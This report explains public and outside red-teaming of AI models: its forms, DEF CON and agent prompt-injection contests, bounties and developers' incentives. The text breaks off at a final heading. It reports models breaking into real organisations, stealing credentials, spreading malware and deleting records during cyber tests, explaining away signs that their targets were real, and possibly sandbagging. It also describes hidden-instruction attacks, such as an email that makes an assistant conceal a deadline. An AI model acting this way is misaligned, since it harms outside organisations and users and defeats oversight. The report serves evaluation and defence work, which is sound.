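# Public red-teaming of AI models: why developers take part, whether it builds trust, and whether it starts a safety race to the top

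## What is public red-teaming, and who takes part?

Public red-teaming is the practice of letting people outside an AI company attack its models and publishing at least some of what they find. Red-teaming in general means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would, in order to find its failures before others do. The term became popular in the United States through Cold War military simulations, in which a red team played the enemy and a blue team the home side. Security professionals adopted it for staged break-ins to buildings and computer networks. AI developers then took it from them, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recounted in 2023 in *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*

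Red-teaming changed meaning as it moved from security to AI. A security red team breaks into systems, whereas most AI red-teamers type messages to a model to see whether they can make it misbehave. CSET (2024) returned to DEF CON, the hacker conference where much of this testing began, and found that people there mostly used "AI red-teaming" to mean attacks through prompts, the text that a user gives a model. They classed attempts to break into the model itself, or into the software around it, separately. A company that reports having red-teamed a model may therefore have tested only how it responds to prompts.

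Software, usually another AI model, can also write the attacks. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They counted 38 that relied on human testers, and the other 190 were automated. Public red-teaming mostly relies on human testers.

### Safeguards, jailbreaks and prompt injections

A safeguard is any training, filter or monitor meant to stop a model from doing harm. For example, if a museum's chatbot for visitors must not give away the answer to the weekly quiz, the safeguard might be a filter that blocks every reply containing the answer.

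A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its safeguards should prevent, such as a visitor's message that gets the chatbot to reveal the quiz answer. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material that the model reads, turning the model against its user or operator. For example, a visitor might ask the chatbot to summarise a web page about dinosaurs, and invisible text on that page might make it end the summary with an advertisement for a toy shop. The visitor may never learn where the advertisement came from. The museum would be red-teaming the chatbot if it asked twenty students to spend an afternoon trying both kinds of attack before the chatbot opens to visitors.

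Real exercises have used similarly harmless challenges. According to CSET, participants at DEF CON in 2023 tried to get models to confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem or to reveal a fake credit card number.

Developers seldom rely on one safeguard. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes "defence-in-depth", in which developers combine safeguards in training, deployment and monitoring after release so that the failure of one does less damage. A tester who gets past a model's training has found a real flaw, but a filter or monitor might still have caught the same attack in the finished product.

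### Who tests, and what they can see

Outside testing takes six main forms, which differ in who does the testing, how much of the system the testers can see, and who learns the results.

| Form | Who tests | What testers can usually see | Who learns the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off public event | Anyone who attends | Inputs and outputs | Organisers and developers; the public through a later report |
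| Online arena with prizes | Anyone who signs up | Inputs and outputs | Organisers and developers; the public through papers |
| Bug bounty | Anyone who accepts the rules, or an invited group | The product as customers use it | The developer; the public only if the rules allow it |
| Government institute | Specialists on the state's payroll | More than the public sees, often before release | The developer and the government; the public in part |
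| Hired evaluator | An outside organisation that the developer picks | Early versions, sometimes with fewer safeguards | The developer; the public through summaries and reports |
| Embedded evaluator | An outside team working inside the company | Internal systems, training records, staff | The developer; the public through reports, often with redactions |

Members of the public can take part through events, arenas and bug bounties. An arena is a website where people attack models from home and compete for prizes, while a bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of flaws. Testers usually have black-box access, meaning they see a model's inputs and outputs but not its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), its training data or the company's internal records. Participants and conditions vary widely. Feffer and colleagues found that some exercises used crowdworkers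 and others used licensed professionals, that some lasted thirty minutes and others two weeks, and that incentives included fixed payment, prize money and an appeal to help make AI safer.

Government institutes get closer access to models. The two most relevant here are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists among its outside testers. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic reported that red-teaming by government staff worked better when they had deeper access to its systems. This is the developer's own judgement, but it is probably true.

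Hired evaluators are organisations or experts that a developer brings in for a particular job. Some specialise in one kind of harm. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* names Thorn, which works on child safety, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which advised on elections. Others specialise in AI itself. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that the US and UK institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had tested its o3 model before release. They tested early checkpoints (versions saved before the model was finished) as well as the final candidates for launch. Hired evaluators are not always paid. OpenAI offers payment to all its assessors, but METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models (the most capable of their time), accepts none for its risk assessments.

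Much of what these organisations do is not red-teaming in the strict sense. OpenAI, in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), reserves that term for stress tests of particular safeguards. It lists three other kinds of outside assessment:

- independent evaluations, in which a team applies its own methods to a question such as how well a model can hack;
- reviews of OpenAI's own testing methods;
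- sessions in which subject experts try the model on tasks from their field and judge how much it would help a novice.

Black-box access to the released product is often not enough for such work. If a model refuses a dangerous request, the tester learns that the safeguard held, but not what the model could do without it. OpenAI therefore gave its biology and cybersecurity testers versions with and without safety measures. It also let several organisations read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, because signs that a model is deliberately underperforming on a test may appear only there.

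An embedded evaluator goes further and works inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators with roughly an employee's access, who can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) supports this approach by citing a failure in July 2026, when OpenAI agents (models that take actions on their own) broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Apollo argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo is seeking this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its reasoning is hard to fault because evaluators can't find a failure in a stage of development they never see.

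Exercises that give participants deeper access involve fewer people. Thousands of people attacked the models at DEF CON in 2023, but they saw only the chatbots' replies. The METR team that Anthropic admitted to its offices in October 2026 had six members. An exercise open to everyone is good at finding failures that the developer's staff would not have thought of, but poor at checking whether the company's account of its safeguards is true. A small team with inside access can check that account, but is not as good at finding unexpected failures.

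### Three meanings of "public"

Red-teaming can be "public" in three ways. Participation is open when almost anyone may try to break the model, results are open when outsiders can read what the testers found, and models are named when those readers can tell whose product failed. A programme may meet only one of these conditions, as when a bug bounty is open to almost anyone but binds its participants to secrecy.

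The 2023 DEF CON event was public mainly because members of the public could take part. Alan Mislove, then an official at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the organisers would give the data to the companies so that they could improve their models. He said a full report would follow, and that the organisers hoped to share data with approved researchers. He announced no plan to publish how each company's model had performed.

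METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the reverse case. Nobody could sign up for it, since Anthropic invited METR, but anyone can read the report, which names the company. It was an evaluation of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, not an attack on a model. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

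Outsiders can test any model they can get hold of, and publish results that name it, without the developer's consent. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* marks most of the past assessments it lists as partnerships, but labels those on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen "No company involvement". Outsiders still need the developer's cooperation to get deeper access.

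Strictly defined, public red-teaming excludes a developer's own contractors and requires some results to be published, so many hired and embedded evaluators are borderline cases. They are included here because frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, now cite them as evidence that outsiders have checked their work. A company can easily take credit for open participation, open results and named models when it offers only one of them. Open participation widens the search for flaws, open results let others check the findings, and named models let customers and rivals compare developers.

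### From DEF CON to embedded evaluators

Closed testing came before public testing. METR's list begins on 17 March 2023 with an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, in partnership with the developers. In May the White House announced a public event. On 21 July companies made commitments at the White House that included security testing by insiders and outsiders, as Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) records. The public event took place at DEF CON that August. AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence organised it, companies supplied eight language models, and the participants included people from 16 community colleges. Mislove hoped the event would help make continuous outside testing a norm.

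The 2024 successor event was less ambitious but had stricter rules. According to CSET, participants tested a single model and reported behaviour that departed significantly from its model card, the document that sets out how the model and its safeguards should behave. Because a model's replies vary at random, one bad output was no longer enough. Participants had to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs, and a team of judges spent the weekend assessing the reports by hand.

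In 2025 and 2026, large contests moved to online arenas. Feffer and colleagues draw on the instructions from two recent exercises, one from UK AISI, published in 2025, and one from Gray Swan, a company that runs such an arena, published in 2026. Testers' targets also changed, ranging from plain chatbots to agents already in use across the exercises in the review. Prompt injection can do far more damage through an agent that reads web pages and acts on what it finds than through a chatbot that can only reply with text.

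In autumn 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI systems acted in ways their developers did not expect, attention turned to placing outside evaluators inside the companies. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to doing this, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. Six days later Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, in which each side expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. That same day more than 100 researchers and practitioners signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter calling for evaluators who are independent of the companies and keep full editorial control.

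On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary White House accord that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff had begun working inside the company. The six staff have company hardware and office space, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, but they cannot access customer data or the architecture of the models.

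OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that they got less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. Older kinds of testing also continue. For example, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that METR's November report on Anthropic came from a separate arrangement that predates the embedding pledge (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

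### Trust, competition and access

Arguments about whether public red-teaming makes AI safer often refer to a "race to the top", meaning competition in which each developer's safety efforts push its rivals to match or exceed them. For instance, if one company wins customers by opening its models to outside attack, its rivals have a reason to open theirs.

In a race to the bottom, each developer cuts back on safety work for fear of falling behind. One company might shorten its testing because a rival is about to release a model, and the rival might then shorten its own.

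Anthropic has talked about a race to the top since the early days of public testing. Its *Red teaming and model evaluations* cites such a race as the reason for releasing costly red-teaming data to other developers, who could use it to make their own models safer. One of those datasets was downloaded hundreds of thousands of times. Downloads show interest, but they don't show whether any rival spent more on safety as a result.

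The dispute over public red-teaming concerns trust, competition and access. It is disputed whether opening a model to attack makes people trust its developer more, and whether it makes the developer more trustworthy. Trust could rise without the developer deserving it, since a reassuring report may raise confidence in an unsafe model. It is also disputed whether competition over safety raises or lowers standards. Access matters because a developer that owns its model can decide who examines it, how closely they may look, and how much of their findings the public can read.

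## What does a developer gain and lose by opening its models to attack?

A company that lets outsiders attack its model uses staff time and risks bad publicity. The most direct return is a list of flaws that its own staff missed. In Anthropic's experience defending its browser agent (a model that operates a web browser for the user) against prompt injection, human security researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks. Anthropic has its own red team and also enters outside arenas. These are a cheap way to get many more people to try attacks, because contestants usually earn money only when an attack works.

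Handling outsiders' reports costs more. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a programme for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks on HackerOne, a platform where people outside a company can report flaws to it. Anthropic also had to set up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

Successful attacks give developers data for building better safeguards. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon got past the safeguards on Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model for general use. Anthropic used their report to train a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and replies. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but that figure covers an attack it already knew about, so it is a poor guide to how well the classifier will block new ones. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one did, so the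 fix inconveniences some customers.

Contests may also help developers hire, since a leaderboard ranks people they may not know by how well they break models. This is a guess based on how contests work, and the benefit is probably small compared with the others.

### Safety scores as a selling point

A business that wants an AI agent to read its email has good reason to ask how easily a stranger could hijack the agent. Anthropic has answered by publishing outside test scores for its own model and its rivals' models. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* said the new model was harder to trick with prompt injection than any other frontier model. The accompanying chart, which the programmer Simon Willison described on his blog, showed results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, the arena company. Given ten attempts, attackers succeeded 33.6% of the time against Opus 4.5, 58.2%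 against OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 60.7% against Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

Anthropic made a similar comparison when it released Opus 5 in July 2026. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the results from the system card, the testing report that accompanies a new model. Attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison (2026) reposted a comment in which Boris Cherny of Anthropic wrote that the model's resistance to prompt injection excited him more than any of its other scores.

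Press coverage also helped the developer. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested in its headline that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in browsers, although the article explained that attackers' success rate fell to zero only with an extra layer of checks switched on. Neither the coverage nor these figures show how many buyers chose Claude because of them.

### Goodwill with governments

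Cooperating over tests can earn a developer goodwill with governments, which matters to companies whose products officials can restrict. The case of Anthropic's Fable 5 shows that this goodwill offers limited protection. In the weeks before the model's launch, the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Anthropic released the model on 9 June alongside Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, intended for selected organisations that defend computer systems.

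Three days later, after learning of Amazon's findings, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) cited the thousands of hours of testing as evidence that the safeguards were more effective than those of any earlier model. The company objected that one narrow finding did not justify a recall affecting hundreds of millions of people. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

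Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic gave the exploit task to eight other models, and all of them produced the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic has an interest in making the finding look minor, but its claim is fairly credible because it named the models it tried, so anyone with Amazon's report could check.

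Earlier cooperation didn't prevent the ban, but it may have shortened it. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to work alongside its evaluators and computing power for its tests. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known US use of export controls of this kind, so other developers had little precedent to guide their planning.

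A developer could suffer some of these losses even if it invited no testers. It would still face attackers once its product was on sale, and it might first hear of a flaw from a regulator.

### Headlines, leaks and legal risk

One drawback of publishing results is unfavorable headlines. Opus 4.5 did better than its rivals on a prompt injection benchmark, but attackers given a hundred attempts still got through 63% of the time. The Decoder's headline acknowledged the model's lead over its rivals but added that strong attacks still beat it "alarmingly often".

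Anthropic got worse press when it published more. Its system card for Opus 4.8 gave separate prompt injection rates for settings such as coding and web browsing. VentureBeat noted that other developers do not do this, but its headline was about the worst setting, where attackers had hijacked the browser agent 31% of the time before safeguards engaged. In coding, single attempts succeeded 7.03% of the time without safeguards and 2.09% with them. Publishing a bad result can still help a developer later. In the system card for Opus 5, Anthropic could report that attackers' success rate without safeguards had fallen from 31.5% to 3.7%.

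Companies that publish less give journalists less to report. VentureBeat compared the developers' disclosures on Anthropic's Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3. All three companies had used outside testers. Anthropic had published attack success rates for each setting, ranging from 0% to 78.6%, while OpenAI had published only benchmark scores and Google only relative improvements.

Other people can also reuse a published attack. Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and its proposal has four criteria:

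- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different harmful tasks it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily someone could find out about it.

By the last criterion, posting a working jailbreak online makes it more severe even though the model has not changed. A developer can reduce this risk by publishing how often attacks succeed but not the attacks themselves.

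Each organisation with access to a model is another place secrets can leak from. Tom's Hardware reported that unauthorised users gained access to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations, after a chain of breaches at suppliers of third-party tools. Testers' accounts and computers create the same kind of risk, though this case was not a red-teaming exercise. Testers with deeper access may also learn trade secrets about how the developer built the model.

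A report of a flaw also creates legal exposure, because the developer can no longer claim ignorance if someone later uses the flaw to harm a customer. Fixing the flaw takes staff away from other work. Before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved people from several teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. It also began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and acknowledged that this hurt its relations with them.

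### When the tests themselves did harm

In 2026, models hacked real organisations during several private tests of their hacking ability. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that protect released products.

After OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Each model was told to retrieve hidden information in a fictional scenario and that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

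The most serious case involved Opus 4.7, which obtained credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Mythos 5 put malicious software online, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One of them belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model stole and used. The third model, an internal research version, broke into a company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the end of July, and neither had noticed anything.

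Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, that its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. It now regretted basing such strong claims on the models' own statements, because further tests suggested that the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real. It also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had deleted records. METR agreed to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks.

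Irregular also tested models for Meta. In August Meta confirmed that one of them had hacked another company during a test, and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, as Hadas Gold reported for CNN. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cited an unnamed source who said the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had changed the company's internal systems. Two developers therefore had the same kind of accident while working with the same contractor. A shared evaluator can build expertise that no single developer would pay for, but its mistakes can affect every developer it works with.

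Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of trouble, and had restarted them by the end of August, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By then it had also asked outside testers who run unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow new rules. By default, testers should cut the test environment off from the internet and verify this before every evaluation. They should tell the model exactly what it may and may not touch, and monitor each run so they can stop it. They should also check that the task is solvable, because a model that can't finish a task tends to look for a way around it.

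These precautions probably make outside testing slower and more expensive, especially for small evaluators. They also don't cover every case. UK AISI reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

This risk comes mainly from tests that switch off a model's safeguards. Public events carry much less of it, since participants usually attack a chatbot or a finished product with those safeguards in place. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July.

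### Why many developers prefer private tests

A developer can get most of the practical benefits of red-teaming without telling the public. Anthropic says the US and UK institutes "materially improved" the security of its systems. The improvement came from what the institutes told the company and would have been the same if Anthropic had never written about it.

| Gain or cost | With a private test | What publicity changes |
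|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Yes | Open entry brings in more kinds of tester |
| Attack data for safeguards | Yes | More attacks, if entry is open |
| Hiring | A little | A leaderboard reveals unknown talent |
| A score to advertise | Only in talks with individual buyers | Anyone can read it and compare products |
| Goodwill with governments | Yes | Officials can point to the results |
| Bad headlines | Only if the results leak | Much more likely |
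| Reuse of attacks | Only if the details leak | Depends on how much detail comes out |
| Staff time and delays | Yes | More pressure for a quick fix |
| Legal exposure | Yes | Injured customers can find the evidence more easily |
| Harm caused by the test | Yes | Little, since access and safeguards matter more |

Advertising is the only benefit of red-teaming that requires publicity, and publicity makes several of the drawbacks worse. A company that considers only its own interests will therefore usually test in private and publish when it expects a flattering score. Much of the benefit of publication goes to other people, because customers can compare products and rivals can learn which attacks to guard against, while any bad headlines fall on the company that publishes.

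Secrecy can fail, though. Fortune (2026) noted that The Information broke the story of Meta's incident and Meta then confirmed it. Anthropic announced its own incidents, so it could explain its response from the start. The coverage was still unflattering. Nolan (2026) introduced Anthropic as the second major AI lab that month to disclose that its models had hacked real organisations.

### Leaders, challengers and open weights

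The balance also depends on a developer's market position. A market leader has the most customers to lose and attracts the most attention from journalists and officials. Buyers already know its name, so a good score adds less. A challenger can use an outside ranking to appear alongside bigger companies, and it would lose fewer customers over a bad result. Anthropic was smaller than Google and OpenAI when it published the Opus 4.5 chart, which fits this account. But it also scored better than either of them, which alone could explain the decision to publish.

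OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 is harder to explain as advertising, because it added prompt injection results to the GPT-5.6 system card even though they were mixed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported a low failure rate against direct attacks and higher rates against attacks through tools and outside content. Perhaps business customers had begun to expect such figures, in which case leaving them out would also have hurt OpenAI.

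Developers that release their models' weights get free testing from anyone who downloads the model, but they can't decide who tests it or what those testers publish.

Flaws are also harder to fix once a developer has released a model's weights. Anthropic could add a classifier to Fable 5 within weeks because it controls the service through which people use the model. A developer can't change copies that people have already downloaded, and anyone who runs a copy can leave out the filters. Testers' findings can improve the next release but do little for the current one. Governments have the same problem. Kimi K2.7 could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5, but an order like the one against Anthropic could not have recalled the copies of Kimi already on people's computers.

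## What have public tests found, and were the flaws fixed?

Public tests of AI models almost always find flaws. Tracing what happens to those flaws is harder, because developers seldom say which report led to which change.

A fix can patch a single flaw or remove a whole class of flaws. Suppose a student discovers that the museum's chatbot gives away the quiz answer when someone asks for it in rhyme. The museum could block requests for rhymes, but that wouldn't stop a student who asks for a riddle instead. If the museum kept the answer in a system that the chatbot cannot read, no message could extract it. AI developers have patched many flaws but removed very few classes of them.

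### The two DEF CON challenges

More than 2,200 people took part in the Generative Red Team challenge at DEF CON in August 2023 and sent nearly 165,000 messages to eight models. Each person had 50 minutes to attempt some of 21 tasks, without knowing which company's model they were testing. The organisers later reported that graders had accepted about 15% of the conversations as successful attacks.

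The event showed that large numbers of ordinary people could find flaws in chatbots, but the public learned almost nothing about whether those flaws were fixed. The organisers did not publish results for each company, so although a developer could study the attacks on its own model, outsiders could not check a year later whether the same attacks still worked.

The 2024 challenge tested only OLMo, an open model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, so everyone knew whose model had failed. About 495 people took part. A panel from the institute paid for reports that showed a need to change OLMo's documentation, so the remedy was a more accurate description of the model. That helps companies decide whether to build on OLMo, but it doesn't stop attacks on the model.

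### Contests against AI agents

The next two large contests ran on Gray Swan's website and targeted agents. Both named the models in their results.

| Contest | Testers | Models | Attempts | Successes | Models named in results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, 2023 | Over 2,200 | 8 | Nearly 165,000 messages | About 15% of conversations | No |
| DEF CON, 2024 | 495 | 1 | Written reports | Judged case by case | Yes |
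| UK AISI and Gray Swan agent challenge, spring 2025 | Almost 2,000 | 22 | 1.8 million | About 62,000 | Yes |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, late 2025 | 464 | 13 | About 272,000 | 8,648 | Yes |

The 2025 agent challenge lasted a month and paid out $171,800. Its organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools, rules for the agent to follow and a violation for attackers to cause. In one, the attacker had to get a shopping assistant to buy a gun for a user it knew was 14. AI systems judged the attempts, and UK AISI's experts settled appeals. Gray Swan kept the models anonymous during the contest so contestants could not target a particular company (Gray Swan, 2025).

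*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reported that attackers got every model to commit every kind of violation. Claude models resisted attacks best. Attackers succeeded in 5.7% of sessions when they talked to the agent directly and in 27.1% when they hid instructions in material the agent would read. This was probably the contest's most useful finding, because companies were starting to give agents access to email and the web, where strangers can leave such material.

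The researchers then replayed 4,700 of the successful attacks against 19 models. One try caused between 20% and 60% of the violations, depending on the model, and ten tries caused nearly all of them on most models. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest.

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena dealt only with hidden instructions and gave attackers a harder task. To win, they usually had to make the agent do harm without leaving any sign of it in its reply to the user. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. An instruction hidden in a marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks normal, so the user misses the deadline.

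In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reported that attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Claude models. The rate was 4.8% for Kimi K2, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 score about the same on a hard science test, so capability alone does not explain the gap. The researchers attribute most of it to how each developer trains its models.

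Attackers succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scored scenarios, but against Opus 4.5 in only 13. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* points out that differences this large can help customers choose a model for work with agents.

The organisers asked companies to switch off the extra filters that some of them add by default, so the rates describe the models without those filters. Attackers could also read the whole conversation before writing their instructions, which a real attacker can rarely do. Both conditions make the models look weaker than they would be in use. But an agent may read thousands of emails and web pages a day, so even a 0.5% success rate would give a persistent attacker a good chance of succeeding.

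Participants also kept finding successful attacks at a roughly constant rate until the contest closed. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) concludes that more effort always produced more successful attacks. Gray Swan sells protection against these attacks, so it has a reason to stress this. But the full paper, whose authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and both government institutes, shows the same pattern.

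Multiple layers of defence slow attackers down. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed a ten-day contest that HackerOne and the training company Hack The Box ran in September 2025. About 98% of the 217 active players solved the introductory task, but only 34% solved the last one, which had several layers of defence.

Gray Swan has kept repeating the Arena with new scenarios and models. It had run six rounds by August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a model from the developer Reflection AI. In October it opened a larger contest with $300,000 in prizes. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection had sponsored it. Another contest, in November, covered 24 models and, as before, participants broke every one. According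 to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

### Developers' own bounties and contests

Developers have also offered money for attacks on their own safeguards, usually for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's early bounties tested its classifiers. In 2024, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype for rewards of up to $15,000, and none found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

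In February 2025 Anthropic put a more usable version online for a week and challenged the public to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid out $55,000. The two results suggest that a developer can make a model more resistant to attack by having it refuse more requests, so a low rate of successful attacks means little without the rate of wrongful refusals. Anthropic's 2026 programme for Fable 5 targeted a different problem, jailbreaks that help with hacking.

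OpenAI's bounties have focused on biology. In July 2025 the company offered $25,000 to the first person who could use one universal jailbreak to get answers to ten dangerous questions from ChatGPT Agent, a model that browses the web and carries out tasks. It made a similar offer for GPT-5. Participants had to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. There was good reason for secrecy, because the attacks could have helped someone build a weapon. The secrecy also meant that outsiders would learn how the safeguards had held up only if OpenAI chose to tell them.

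OpenAI took a more open approach with gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights it released in August 2025. It offered $500,000 in prizes on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, to teams that found previously unreported flaws, and it promised to publish a dataset of the confirmed findings. Anyone could take part, and everyone knew which model was being tested. But because the weights were already public, the findings were mainly useful for later models.

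### What happened after the reports

The clearest account of a repair comes from a government test, not a public contest. In July 2025 CAISI found two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. According to OpenAI, they could in some circumstances have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was working on and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The vulnerabilities looked useless at first because other protections blocked them. CAISI got past those protections by combining the vulnerabilities with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the combination worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day.

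The vulnerabilities were faults in ordinary software, which engineers know how to correct. Agent hijacking is a form of prompt injection, which has no known equivalent fix. The Decoder noted that OpenAI itself conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. A model receives its user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text. Training makes it better at distinguishing the user's instructions from any on the page, but not completely reliable.

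UK AISI also tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen reports. OpenAI said some led to engineering fixes and others to new training for its classifiers. Anthropic made a more ambitious claim after government testers found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful requests. It said it restructured its safeguards to deal with the underlying class of flaw instead of blocking the one attack. That is the right kind of response, but the only evidence outsiders have that it worked is Anthropic's own account.

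Public contests lead to repairs less directly. After the Injection Arena, Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, for use in training. UK AISI and CAISI received everything. The public got the test scenarios and 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, but not on any closed model.

This arrangement stops developers from training on attacks that broke a rival's model, even if the same attacks would break their own. Only 44 attacks broke Opus 4.5, but they were the most dangerous in the collection. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed them on the other models, the attacks succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each one. Only Anthropic received them, so Google could train Gemini on the attacks contestants had used against Gemini, but not on the ones that had broken the stronger Opus 4.5. If developers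 pooled their attacks, they would probably fix more flaws, but each extra recipient would also make a leak more likely.

The replays also suggest that companies share many flaws. A single attack template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A developer that blocks the template protects its own model against that one attack, but the model still has the tendency that the template exploits, and other companies' models remain vulnerable.

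For this reason the researchers recommend defences outside the model, such as limiting what an agent may do after it has read text from a stranger. Anthropic has built similar defences into some of its products. One layer scans incoming material for hidden instructions and another blocks dangerous actions, so an attacker has to beat both. In Anthropic's own tests, attacks on the browser agent failed in all 129 scenarios when both layers were on. This is the closest any developer has come to removing prompt injection as a class, at least in one product, although 129 scenarios cannot cover everything attackers will think of.

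### Do newer models take longer to break?

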